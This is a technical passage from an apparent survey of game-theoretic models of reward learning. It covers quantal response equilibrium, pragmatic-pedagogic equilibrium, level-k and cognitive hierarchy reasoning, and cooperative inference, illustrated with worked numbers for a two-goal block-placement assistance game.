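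The uninformative equilibrium sustains itself because the human gains nothing by choosing the first block well if the learner ignores it. She gets about 0 if she wants A and about 2 if she wants B, whichever way she plays. She may as well choose at random, and the learner is then right to ignore her choice. At β = 2, the learner's occasional mistakes break this equilibrium by rewarding a human who places her block informatively. At β = 5, the mistakes are too rare to do this, so the more careful pair can get stuck earning 1.60, less than the 1.92 that the more careless pair earns.

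The learner's mistakes are what matter here. When the human has β = 5 and the learner has β = 2, the informative equilibrium is the only one, and they earn 1.96. An AI system's noise, unlike a person's, is partly a design choice, so a designer could in principle use it to escape the bad equilibrium. But this result is for one small game, and in most tasks the learner's random errors would cause problems of their own.

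The multiplicity is a problem for a learner that has to interpret a single block. It may know the payoffs, the prior and the exact β of the person in front of it, and still not know whether "side" means A with near certainty or means nothing. These are the average payoffs at β = 5 if the two players settle on their readings separately:

| | Learner takes "side" as a sign of A | Learner ignores "side" |
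|---|---|---|
| Human places her block as a signal | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Human places it almost at random | 1.01 | 1.60 |

If the human places at random and the learner reads the placement as a signal, the learner abandons B, the more likely goal, half the time for no reason. It should act on "side" only if it thinks the chance that she is signalling is above about 60%. QRE does not provide a way to estimate that chance, because it assumes that the players already agree.

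Choosing a starting point for the iteration does not remove the difficulty. Starting from the literal learner, which seems sensible, leads to the uninformative equilibrium at β = 5, because that learner's belief of 1/3 is below the threshold of 0.39.

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed a different way to select an equilibrium. At β = 0 the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose at random. As β rises, this equilibrium traces a curve, called the principal branch, which in almost all games leads to one particular Nash equilibrium. In the block game it leads to the informative equilibrium. The uninformative equilibrium at β = 5 lies on a separate curve, which appears only once β passes about 2.75.

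Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, note that simple iteration is guaranteed to work only when β is small enough. To follow the branch, they recommend methods that trace the curve itself, because it can turn back so that β temporarily falls along it. The block game has such a bend just below β = 1.5, where there are three equilibria for a narrow range of β. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) shows that some games with only one Nash equilibrium, including the prisoner's dilemma, can also have several logit equilibria at finite β.

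The principal branch lets a designer choose an equilibrium in a principled way, but it is a mathematical convention, and a particular person may have settled into a different equilibrium. For example, someone who has found that her robot ignores where she puts the first block has good reason to stop thinking about where to put it.

### The pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, applied this kind of equilibrium to the assistance game. Earlier work had shown how to compute the best pair of strategies, but only for two perfectly rational players who could agree on them beforehand. Fisac and colleagues wanted a solution for a human who makes mistakes and has no prior agreement with the robot. They adapted a model of human teaching by the psychologists Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, in which a teacher noisily favours examples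 that will lead the student to the right belief. Unlike that teacher, the human in the assistance game teaches only to the extent that it makes the robot more helpful.

The central quantity is Q(*s*, *b*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the total reward the pair can expect from state *s* if the robot's belief is *b*, the two take actions *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ, and the true goal is θ. In this version the human sees the start of the robot's action before she commits to her own. She then chooses by the exponential rule (∝ means "is proportional to"):

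P(*a*ᴴ | *s*, *b*, *a*ᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(*s*, *b*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ))

The robot uses the same probabilities to update its belief:

*b*′(θ) ∝ P(*a*ᴴ | *s*, *b*, *a*ᴿ; θ) *b*(θ)

It makes no mistakes itself. It picks the action with the highest expected Q, averaging over the goals it considers possible and over what the human may do:

*a*ᴿ = argmax Σ_θ *b*(θ) Σ_aᴴ P(*a*ᴴ | *s*, *b*, *a*ᴿ; θ) Q(*s*, *b*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

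Finally, Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next step, where the robot will hold the new belief *b*′:

Q(*s*, *b*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) = R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) + γ E[Q(*s*′, *b*′, *a*′ᴴ, *a*′ᴿ; θ)]

The equations are circular because of *b*′, the robot's next belief. The human's choice depends on Q, Q depends on *b*′, and *b*′ depends on how the human chooses. The four equations therefore have to hold together, and Fisac and colleagues solve them backwards from the end of the task, finding a fixed point at each step. The human is pedagogic because Q includes the effect of her action on the robot's belief, and the robot is pragmatic because it accounts for this. Neither player has a reasoning depth, as H2 and R3 do, because each predicts the other correctly and the chain of "she thinks that I think" does not end.

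The equations also assume that the human knows the robot's belief. She can't observe it, but Fisac and colleagues suppose that she infers it from the robot's actions, and they count her misjudgements as part of the noise in her choices.

They tested the solution on a simulated cooking task called ChefWorld. A human and a robot prepare a meal from spinach, tomatoes and bread, and only the human knows the recipe. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits on her second turn. A robot that reads her literally doesn't learn the recipe from this. A pragmatic robot that sees the same actions reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added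 the spinach, so it concludes that she wants soup and purées the tomatoes.

With four recipes and a robot that initially found them equally likely, the pair cooked the right meal with these frequencies:

| Human's β | Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Infinite (perfectly rational) | 71% | 100% |

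The equilibrium helps little when the human is very noisy, because her actions give a pragmatic robot little information. At β = 2.5 it does about as well as standard inverse reinforcement learning does with a perfect human. The improvement from 46% to 97% may come partly from the human's teaching and partly from the robot's interpretation of it, since the standard condition has neither: the human there acts as an expert who ignores the robot's inferences. No people took part, and the simulated human behaved exactly as the robot assumed. The table therefore shows how much a pair can gain from understanding each other perfectly, but not how much a robot would gain by assuming this of a real cook.

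In ChefWorld, success rises steadily with β, and the trap seen in the block game does not appear. But making the robot perfectly rational does not always remove the trap. When the robot never errs, the block game has an uninformative equilibrium at every value of the human's β, because the robot never makes the mistakes that would encourage her to signal. Once her β is above about 0.69, the informative equilibrium exists as well.

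Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium may not be unique. They give the example of a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red for red is the obvious code, but pressing red for blue works just as well if both players use it. They suggest that people would settle on the obvious code, as they do with other conventions, and that robots will need to anticipate this. This is reasonable for the buttons, but it helps less in the block game, where the payoffs already rule out a reversed code and the question is whether the human is using any code at all.

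### How much can QRE explain?

The discussion so far has used the logit formula for noise, but the original theory is more general. It adds a random disturbance with an average of zero to the payoff of each option, and the player takes whichever option then looks best. The logit formula follows if the disturbances are independent draws from one particular distribution. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that, without this restriction, the theory can fit any pattern of behaviour in any finite game, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the disturbances must be independent across options, or must have the same distribution for every option. The theory starts to exclude behaviour only when both conditions apply.

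*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) shows that a modeler who is free to choose the disturbances can explain a person who picks the worse of two options 90% of the time. In its example, the options are worth 1 and 2, and only the worse one has a disturbance, which is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so it averages zero. Nine times out of ten, the worse option appears to be worth 3, and the person takes it.

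Haile and colleagues conclude that if known payoffs place no limits on behaviour, then behaviour in a single game cannot reveal anything about unknown payoffs. They considered this a minor issue for laboratory economics, where the experimenter sets the payoffs. It matters more in reward learning, where the learner is trying to find out the payoffs and everything it infers from one kind of choice depends on what it assumes about the noise.

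Goeree and colleagues replied to an earlier draft of the objection by restricting the noise, though not as tightly as the logit formula does. A "regular" QRE has to satisfy four conditions. Every option has some chance of being chosen, and the probabilities change smoothly with payoffs. An option becomes more likely when its own payoff rises and the others stay the same. Within a game, options with higher expected payoffs are chosen more often. In their later primer, Goeree and colleagues add that independent and identically distributed disturbances, which nearly every application assumes, are enough to give predictions that data could refute. How much these predictions exclude depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a QRE with such disturbances can accommodate any rate of cooperation below one half, which they concede is not much of a restriction.

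Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, propose a middle course that keeps the four conditions. They also assume that all players respond to payoffs in the same way, that only differences in payoff matter, and that the names of the options don't. In their examples, these additions more than halve the range of behaviour the theory allows.

In the block game, a human who wants A always does better with "side", so under regular QRE she plays it more than half the time, and the learner's belief in A after "side" must be above 1/9, or about 0.11. Since the prior is 0.2, "side" could still count as evidence against A. The symmetry conditions rule this out because they imply that a human who wants B plays "side" at most half the time, which keeps the belief from falling below the prior. Any belief from 0.2 to near certainty remains possible, and this range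 includes both of the stable equilibria at β = 5. The reply to Haile and colleagues therefore successfully defends QRE as a testable theory, but a learner needs more restrictive assumptions than the ones that make it testable.

β may also not carry over from one task to another. Haile and colleagues point out that researchers typically estimate a new value for each version of an experiment. In one study, a single distribution of noise explained behaviour across several versions of a game. Another study formally tested a fixed distribution and rejected it, and a third found that a fixed distribution predicted badly across different games. Ghosal and colleagues propose that a learner calibrate β on a task with a known reward. This assumes that the value still holds when the reward is unknown and, in a game, when the learner itself behaves differently.

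### Correlated play, and games between AI systems

Logit QRE also assumes that the players' errors are independent, so in a game with simultaneous moves the probability of any pair of actions is the product of their separate probabilities. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) drops this assumption. It starts from the older idea of correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions and privately recommends to each player her part of it, and no player expects to gain by disobeying. The paper relaxes this condition by letting each player forgo a limited gain from disobeying, with a separate limit for each action she might be told to take. Many distributions over joint actions satisfy these limits. The theory selects the one with the highest entropy, so each set of limits gives exactly one prediction. The mediator is only a device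 for describing correlated behaviour and need not exist.

They compared the new model with logit QRE using existing data on human players in twelve two-by-two games, and added 201,600 decisions by six OpenAI models in the same games. They scored each model's predictions by KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between predicted and observed behaviour and is zero for a perfect fit.

| Players in the twelve games | Correlated QRE | Logit QRE |
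|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| AI and AI | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Human and AI | 0.100 | 0.089 |

Correlated QRE fits human play much better, play between AI models slightly better, and human–AI play worse. The AI models also played seven games with more actions and one three-player game. Correlated QRE had the better average fit in six of the seven, and it fit better in all 56 comparisons in the three-player game. Logit QRE fit best in some games where models from the GPT-5 family nearly always played the Nash equilibrium. Correlated QRE selects the most spread-out distribution, which makes such concentrated play hard to match.

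The human–AI result is less informative than it looks, because no human in these data played against an AI. Zhao and colleagues built the human–AI cases by multiplying the frequencies of human choices by the frequencies of AI choices. This makes the two independent, which favours the model that assumes independence. The wins for correlated QRE are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Zhao and colleagues scored both models on the same data they used to fit them. In a two-by-two game, correlated QRE has four adjustable limits and logit QRE has only β, while the data contain only three free probabilities. Correlated QRE still fitted imperfectly, so it cannot match every dataset, but the objection of Haile and colleagues applies to it with some force. A test on games left out of the fitting would be more convincing.

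Correlated QRE has so far only been suggested for reward learning. It describes players who know all the payoffs and move at the same time, whereas a learner that sees the human's move before making its own needs a theory of how to interpret that move.

Most other recent uses of QRE in machine learning do not involve a human player. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use a version that also accounts for risk aversion to train AI agents that interact with one another. They favour it because its equilibrium changes only gradually when estimated payoffs are slightly wrong, whereas a Nash equilibrium can jump to quite different behaviour. Agents trained this way also coped better with unfamiliar partners.

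The case most easily confused with a reward-learning game is Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to standard RLHF. Two language-model policies each produce a response to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people would prefer its response to the other's. A penalty discourages both from moving far from a reference model. As Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, explain, this game has a unique QRE. If π_ref is the reference model, the equilibrium policy π gives response *y* the probability

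π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) exp(β P(*y* beats π))

where P(*y* beats π) is the chance that people prefer *y* to a response drawn from π itself. The policy appears on both sides, as in any QRE. But β is now the inverse of the penalty's weight, a training setting that the developers choose, and it measures nothing about human error. The two players who predict each other are both policies. Human preferences enter only as a fixed table of payoffs, so if annotators began choosing their answers for their effect on the trained model, the equilibrium would make no allowance for it.

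## Level-k reasoning: a fixed number of steps

In a quantal response equilibrium, the players predict each other correctly, but the same two players can have more than one set of correct predictions, as in the block game. Level-k reasoning does not require correct predictions. Each player starts from a simple guess about how an unthinking opponent would act, works out a response, perhaps works out the response to that response, and stops after a fixed number of steps. Once the starting guess and the amount of noise are fixed, this procedure gives a single prediction.

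Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, studied such reasoning with a contest. Between 15 and 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to a fraction *p* of the average. If *p* is 2/3, someone who thinks the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. Someone who thinks the others will all pick 33 picks 22, and one more step leads to 15. A player who reasons *n* steps chooses 50*p*ⁿ. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Nobody chose 0 in the first round when *p* was 1/2 or 2/3, and almost half of the choices were near the numbers for one or two steps.

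In general, a level-0 player follows a fixed rule without reasoning about the opponent, and a level-*k* player gives the best response to an opponent at level *k* − 1. According to *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012), level-0 players need not exist, because level 0 is mainly a level-1 player's starting assumption about other people.

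Level-k reasoning is also less demanding than equilibrium reasoning, since no player has to find a set of mutually consistent strategies. Crawford and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, but think people stop early mainly because they expect others to. If this is right, the number of steps a person giving feedback takes depends partly on what she believes about the learner, and could change when she finds out how the system works.

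### Noise at every step

A level-k player in the basic model always picks a best response, which is too strict to fit real choices. *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1994) combined levels with the exponential rule for noisy choice, a model now usually called quantal level-k. The follow-up, *On Players Models of Other Players* (1995), tested five boundedly rational types in games with three options per player. The types differed in their model of other players and in how well they identified the best option given that model.

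In the 1994 model, level 0 chooses at random. If u(*c*, P) is the expected payoff from option *c* against an opponent who chooses with probabilities P, the next two levels are

P₁(*c*) ∝ exp(β₁ u(*c*, P₀))

P₂(*c*) ∝ exp(β₂ u(*c*, P̂₁))

Here P̂₁ is what a level-2 player believes about a level-1 player. She computes it with the first formula but may use the wrong β, so she can misjudge how careless other people are as well as how deeply they think.

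Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared quantal level-k with four other models, including quantal response equilibrium and level-k without the exponential rule. They fitted each model to part of the data from ten earlier studies and tested it on the rest. Quantal level-k predicted best overall, which suggests that noise and limited depth are separate features of behaviour and that a good model needs both. But the fitted parameters often made little sense under their intended interpretation, so the model's success is weak evidence that people go through these particular steps. The data also came from people playing unfamiliar games once, so they are more informative about a new annotator than about someone who has lived with the same robot for years.

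Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, used quantal level-k to infer drivers' rewards from recordings of traffic. Their level-0 driver is short-sighted, and a level-*k* driver plans on the assumption that the others are at level *k* − 1. The method starts with equal odds on every level and updates them after each move:

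P(*k* | moves so far) ∝ P_k(latest move) × P(*k* | earlier moves)

One method estimates drivers' rewards and their levels of reasoning together. It explained the drivers' behaviour better than a method that fixed in advance which driver would lead and which would follow. The learner in that study only observed the drivers' game with one another. In a reward-learning game the learner is also a player, so the levels alternate between human and learner.

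### From H0 to R3

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build their chain of players from quantal level-k, with H0 at level 0, R1 at level 1, and so on. The formulas below use *a* for the human's action, *r* for the learner's response, *b*(θ) for the learner's prior, and separate coefficients βᴴ and βᴿ for human and learner. Q(*a*, *r*; θ) is the reward the pair earns from *a* and *r*, plus what they could earn afterwards if both knew θ.

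**H0** takes her own reward and produces a probability for each action. Q₀ is the value of an action to someone working alone:

P₀(*a* | θ) ∝ exp(βᴴ Q₀(*a*; θ))

**R1** takes the prior, the action it saw and H0's probabilities. It produces a belief and then a noisy response:

b₁(θ | *a*) ∝ P₀(*a* | θ) *b*(θ)

P₁(*r* | *a*) ∝ exp(βᴿ Σ_θ b₁(θ | *a*) Q(*a*, *r*; θ))

**H2** takes her reward and R1's response probabilities. She values each action by what the pair will earn on average once R1 has responded, and chooses accordingly:

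Q₂(*a*; θ) = Σ_r P₁(*r* | *a*) Q(*a*, *r*; θ)

P₂(*a* | θ) ∝ exp(βᴴ Q₂(*a*; θ))

**R3** takes the prior, the action and H2's probabilities. It updates its belief as R1 does, but with P₂ in place of P₀, and then picks the best response without error:

b₃(θ | *a*) ∝ P₂(*a* | θ) *b*(θ)

*r* = argmax Σ_θ b₃(θ | *a*) Q(*a*, *r*; θ)

A designer has to build only R3, which simulates the other three players to interpret what a person does. H2 needs to know the learner's prior because she has to predict what R1 will conclude. The definition of Q is also optimistic, since it assumes that all uncertainty about the goal disappears after one exchange. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify games in which this assumption is correct.

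### The block game, one player at a time

In the block game, the learner gives goal A a prior probability of 0.2. If H0 is perfectly rational and R1's β is 1, then after "side" R1's belief in A is 1/3, the highest a literal learner's belief can be. With that belief, R1 expects a reward of 2/3 from placing its own block at the side and 4/3 from placing it on top.

With β at 1, R1 plays side after "side" with probability 1/(1 + exp(2/3)), or about 0.34. After "top", R1 is certain of B and expects a reward of 2 from side and 0 from top, but it mistakenly plays top with probability 1/(1 + exp(2)), or about 0.12.

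H2 uses these two probabilities to value her options. If she wants A and plays "side", she earns 2 when R1 also plays side and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.68. The other values follow in the same way:

| H2's block | Average reward if she wants A | Average reward if she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

H2 prefers "side" for A and "top" for B. H0 lacked the second preference, and H2 has it because R1 completes B more reliably after "top".

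If H2 always takes the better option, R3 becomes certain that the goal is A after "side" and B after "top". It then places the last block correctly, and the pair earns 2 whichever goal the human has. This works from any prior that gives her actual goal a probability above zero, so H2 gets the shape she wants even if R3 began almost sure she wanted the other one.

R3 is less confident if it assumes that H2 sometimes errs. After "side", its belief in A is 0.31 if H2's β is 1, 0.71 if β is 5, and 0.95 if β is 10. R3 builds A only if this belief exceeds one half, which requires a β above about 2.7.

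### Why R1 has to make mistakes

H2's preference for "top" when she wants B comes entirely from R1's errors. If R1 never erred, it would answer "side" with "top" and "top" with "side", completing B both times. H2 would then earn 2 from either placement if she wanted B and 0 from either if she wanted A, so she would be indifferent under both goals. If she chose at random, R3 would learn nothing from her block and its belief would stay at 0.2, below even R1's 1/3.

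R3 makes no errors itself, but it assumes that the human expects a learner that does. That is a reasonable assumption about people who have watched robots fail. R3's certainty can also depend on the human responding to every tiny difference those failures make, which is less reasonable to assume.

The next table shows how rational H2 has to be for R3's belief in A to reach 0.9 after she chooses "side". The middle column is the amount she gains by choosing "top" over "side" when she wants B.

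| β of R1 | H2's gain from "top" when she wants B | β that H2 needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 54 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 0.069 | 52 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 1,410 |

H2 has difficulty when R1 is either very noisy or very careful. A very noisy R1 responds almost the same way to either block, so her choice hardly matters. A very careful R1 almost never makes the mistakes that "top" would help her avoid.

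Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive the rates. When the prior *b* on goal A is below 1/3 and R1's β is large, H2's gain is approximately 2 exp(−κβᴿ), where

κ = 2(1 − 3*b*) / (1 + *b*)

At *b* = 0.2, κ is 2/3, so the human's β must grow faster than exp(κβᴿ) for R3 to approach certainty as both players become more rational. As R1's β falls towards zero, the human's β must grow faster than 1/βᴿ. If the prior on A is 1/3 or more, the human's β does not need to grow exponentially. Above 1/3, the literal learner answers "side" with side more often than not, so the human's choice matters even when R1 is careful.

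The exponential case is the one where the literal learner fails, so a designer would most want R3 to help there. In the mathematical limit, H2 acts on any advantage, however small, but few people would choose their block for an average gain of 0.0025 when a misplaced block means a loss of 2.

### When one round is enough

For some games, the reasoning can stop at R3 without losing anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call them action-separable assistance games and define them by two conditions, which apply in the limit of full rationality:

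- **Disjoint signals.** Every goal has its own set of best actions for H2, and no action is best for two goals.
- **No cost of signalling.** If the human takes any of the actions that signal her goal and the learner responds as well as possible, the pair earns as much as it could have if both had known the goal from the start.

The theorem is that the limiting strategies of H2 and R3 in such a game form an optimal equilibrium of the whole game, including everything after the first exchange.

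Because the signals are disjoint, R3 becomes certain of the true goal after the human's first action, and from then on it can act as if it had always known the goal. Because signalling doesn't reduce the reward, the pair earns as much as a fully informed pair could. No pair of strategies can do better, so these are optimal. They are also an equilibrium, because the two players share one payoff, and a player who gained by changing strategy alone would raise that payoff above its maximum.

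Solving an assistance game exactly usually requires planning over every belief the learner might hold. With this result, the designer of an action-separable game can instead compute H2's best actions for each goal and check the two conditions. The running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and learner actions. If two goals share a best action, or if sending a signal reduces the reward, the algorithm rejects the game as outside the class.

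The block game meets both conditions. The "side" placement signals goal A, the "top" placement signals goal B, and each is correct for the goal it signals. The game with paperclips and staples fails both conditions. A human who values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51 has to give up 0.02 on her own turn to show that she wants a mixture. She also has only three combinations of two items to signal infinitely many possible values of θ.

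That second failure is more general. Disjoint signals require at least as many human actions as goals, whereas the house-building assistant described earlier had to handle more than 10^400 possible houses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention games in which one action is best for several goals, so that each step only narrows the possibilities, but leave them to future work. Their theorem describes a small class of games in which the human can reveal the goal completely without losing any reward. It also assumes that the human is H2, and R3 can go badly wrong with someone who is not.

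### The choice of level 0

Every higher-level player depends on level 0, so the designer has to decide how an unthinking human would behave. In most economic applications, a level-0 player chooses at random from all available actions. In the assistance game, the level-0 human, H0, is instead a literal demonstrator, who pursues her goal as if nobody were learning from her.

In the block game, either choice leads to the same code. If level 0 places her block at random, R1 learns nothing from it, so its belief stays at 0.2. With β at 1, R1 then answers "side" with side 23% of the time and "top" with top 12% of the time. These probabilities still differ because of the payoffs: after "top", only one response is any good under either goal. So H2 still prefers "side" for A and "top" for B, and a sufficiently rational H2 still makes R3 certain.

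They cannot do so for the red and blue buttons described earlier, which have no effect on the task. Suppose the human is equally likely to want the red or the blue object. If level 0 presses at random, R1 learns nothing from the press and is equally likely to fetch either object. H2 therefore gains nothing by choosing one button over the other, and under the exponential rule she presses each half the time. R3 then faces the same random presses as R1. This repeats at every level, so further reasoning never produces a convention. Noise in R1 doesn't help, because it is the same after both buttons.

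A slight bias in level 0 is enough to change this. Suppose level 0 presses the button that matches her object 51% of the time. After the red button is pressed, R1's belief in red is 0.51, so R1 is slightly more likely to fetch the red object. H2 then does a little better by pressing the matching button, and if she is rational enough she always does so, which makes R3 certain of her object. If level 0 had leaned the other way by the same amount, the players would have arrived at the reverse code with equal confidence. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the code that emerges in the block game to a focal point, an option that people settle on because it seems the obvious one, and here H0 supplies the shared sense of what is obvious.

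Economists found the same need for a literal starting point in games where messages don't directly affect payoffs. Equilibrium analysis gives such messages no built-in meaning, but Crawford and colleagues point out that the choice of level 0 does. They start from a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes her. When interests conflict, higher levels can reverse the meaning. They illustrate this with a story from the Chinese historical novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the fleeing general Cao Cao must choose between two roads. His pursuer, Kongming, lights campfires along one of them and waits there in ambush. Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, chooses that road and is caught. By their count, Cao Cao reasoned two steps and Kongming three. In the two-button game, both players want the same object fetched, so neither has a reason to reverse the code.

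For some purposes a random level 0 is better because it creates no conventions. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) studies AI agents that cooperate with partners they never trained with, in a card game where players see everyone's cards except their own. The first trained level learns to play with a uniformly random player, so it can use only what a hint literally reveals. Two teams that train separately from the same level 0 should also, in principle, reach the same strategies, so their agents could play together.

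Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) make a similar choice in *Off-Belief Learning*. Their agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy had produced them but, unlike an ordinary level-k agent, expects future actions to come from its own new policy. When the fixed policy is random, the agent learns the best strategy that uses no inferences from other players' behaviour. Hu and colleagues can then start another level from that strategy, which adds such inferences gradually.

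A reward learner usually benefits from making the inferences that these agents avoid, since a person's behaviour is its main evidence about her goal. Payoffs also seem to guide people even when they are not thinking strategically. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) replaced the random level 0 with simple rules, such as favouring the option with the highest possible payoff or the one with the best worst case. This greatly improved the predictions of level-k and of two related models. The result makes a level 0 who pursues her own goal more believable than one who acts at random, but the rules concern games with known payoffs and no messages, so they don't show how people read an unfamiliar signal.

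However, any error in the literal demonstrator H0, such as a badly chosen list of options or a wrong β, carries over to R3, because H2's behaviour depends on what R1 concludes from H0.

### What further levels add

In an action-separable game and in the limit of full rationality, H4 and R5 cannot improve on the earlier levels. With ordinary amounts of noise, further levels can make a large difference, but they don't always help. The table continues the chain for the block game with a prior of 0.2 and the same β for every player. Each entry is the learner's belief in A after "side".

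| Learner | All players have β = 2 | All players have β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| R3 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| R5 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| R7 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| R9 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| R11 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| R13 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

At β = 2, every level strengthens the signal a little, but R9 is the first learner that would build A, and it assumes a human who reasons eight steps. At β = 5, further reasoning removes the little information the literal learner had. A careful R1 gives H2 little reason to signal. R3 therefore concludes less from her block than R1 did, which gives H4 even less reason to signal to R3.

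The two columns end at quantal response equilibria. A chain in which every player responds noisily to the one before can settle only where another step changes nothing, and with a common β, such a point is by definition a quantal response equilibrium. At β = 2 the chain approaches the informative equilibrium, where the belief is 0.917. At β = 5 it reaches the uninformative one, where the belief is near 0.204. In the theorem, R3's certainty thus depends on letting the human's β be much larger than the learner's.

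Research on teaching offers another account of what recursion does, in which the players care only about conveying the right idea. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) describes a teacher who picks signals and a learner who interprets them. The learner's belief in a goal after a signal is proportional to the goal's prior probability times how often the teacher would use that signal for it. The teacher uses a signal for a goal in proportion to how strongly the learner would then believe in that goal, times any initial preference for the signal. Each rule depends on the other, and Yang and colleagues show that with even priors the players can solve both by repeatedly rescaling a table of numbers, a procedure called Sinkhorn iteration.

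For the block game, the table has a 1 wherever a placement is compatible with a goal:

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 1 | 1 |
| Top | 0 | 1 |

Rescaling each column to sum to 1 gives the human's choices for each goal. Under B she plays each option half the time, as H0 does. Rescaling each row to sum to 1 then gives the learner's beliefs. If the goals are equally likely at the start, the belief in A after "side" is 2/3, the same as R1's. Another column step lowers the chance of "side" under B from 1/2 to 1/4, and another row step raises the belief to 4/5. The next pair of steps raises it to 6/7. Each pair adds one human and one learner to the chain.

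Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, work through this same table, starting with the rows. After *k* rounds the learner's belief is 1 − 1/(2*k*), so it approaches certainty slowly and takes ten rounds to reach 95%. R3 reaches certainty at once because H2, in the limit, always takes her best option, whereas this teacher favours signals only in proportion to how good they are. More steps of reasoning can therefore partly substitute for more decisive choice.

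Whether repetition leads to perfect understanding depends on the starting table. Yang and colleagues proved that, when there are as many signals as goals and the priors are uniform, repetition leads to perfect understanding only if there is exactly one way to match every goal with a different compatible signal. The block game has one such matching, with "side" for A and "top" for B. Two meaningless buttons have two matchings, and all the entries in their table are equal, so rescaling never favours one matching over the other.

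Uneven priors cause a different problem. If A has a prior probability of 0.2 and the teacher starts with no preference between the placements, the learner's belief in A after "side" rises from 0.33 to 0.38 and then levels off at 0.40. The repeated rescaling forces both placements to occur equally often overall. Since A is the goal only 20% of the time, the teacher must also use "side" for B another 30% of the time. With a belief in A of only 0.40, the learner still builds B, however many steps it takes. A human who cares about the finished shape doesn't have to use the placements equally often, and H2 can keep "side" entirely for A.

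*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares full iteration with stopping after one step. One example has three apples, some of them red. "Two are red" is literally true when all three are, but people normally take it to mean exactly two. Full iteration produces the "exactly" reading for every number, while one step leads to the right conclusion only half the time on average. But people may simply have learned what number words imply, so the match doesn't show that they iterate in their heads.

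They also simulated pairs whose starting tables differed slightly, as those of a real human and learner would. Full iteration preserved more of the communication than a single step, but it became less robust to these differences when the players chose more greedily, concentrating on the signals that looked best. A small difference can change which matching of signals to goals ranks highest, and two very greedy players can then end up with completely different codes. H2 in the one-round theorem is maximally greedy, so the guarantee depends on the human and learner starting from the same H0.

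## Cognitive hierarchy and the depths that people show

A level-k player assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than she does, which is implausible for a large group. Among a thousand annotators, some will think about what the system learns from their ratings and others will rate without considering it, so a player who knows this should respond to the mixture.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, built a model of players who do so. Level-0 players choose at random, with every option equally likely. The share of players at each level *k* follows a Poisson distribution:

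f(*k*) = exp(−τ) τᵏ / *k*!

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps. A player at level *k* overlooks the possibility that anyone else reasons as far as she does. She knows how common the lower levels are relative to one another, and rescales their shares so that they sum to 1:

g_k(*h*) = f(*h*) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(*k* − 1)), for every level *h* below *k*

She then gives the best response to that mixture.

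Camerer and colleagues justify the assumption that each player thinks others reason less deeply than she does with evidence that people overrate their own skill. They base the Poisson distribution of levels on the limits of working memory. Each step of reasoning includes all the calculations of the steps before it, so fewer and fewer people should go on to the next one. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of level *k* to level *k* − 1 is τ/*k*, which falls as *k* rises. When Camerer and colleagues estimated the share of each level separately, up to level 7, the log-likelihood differed from the Poisson model's by less than 1% in four of five datasets.

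### A guessing game by hand

This example returns to Nagel's guessing contest, with a target of 2/3 of the average and τ set to 1.5. The group is large enough that one person's guess hardly changes the average.

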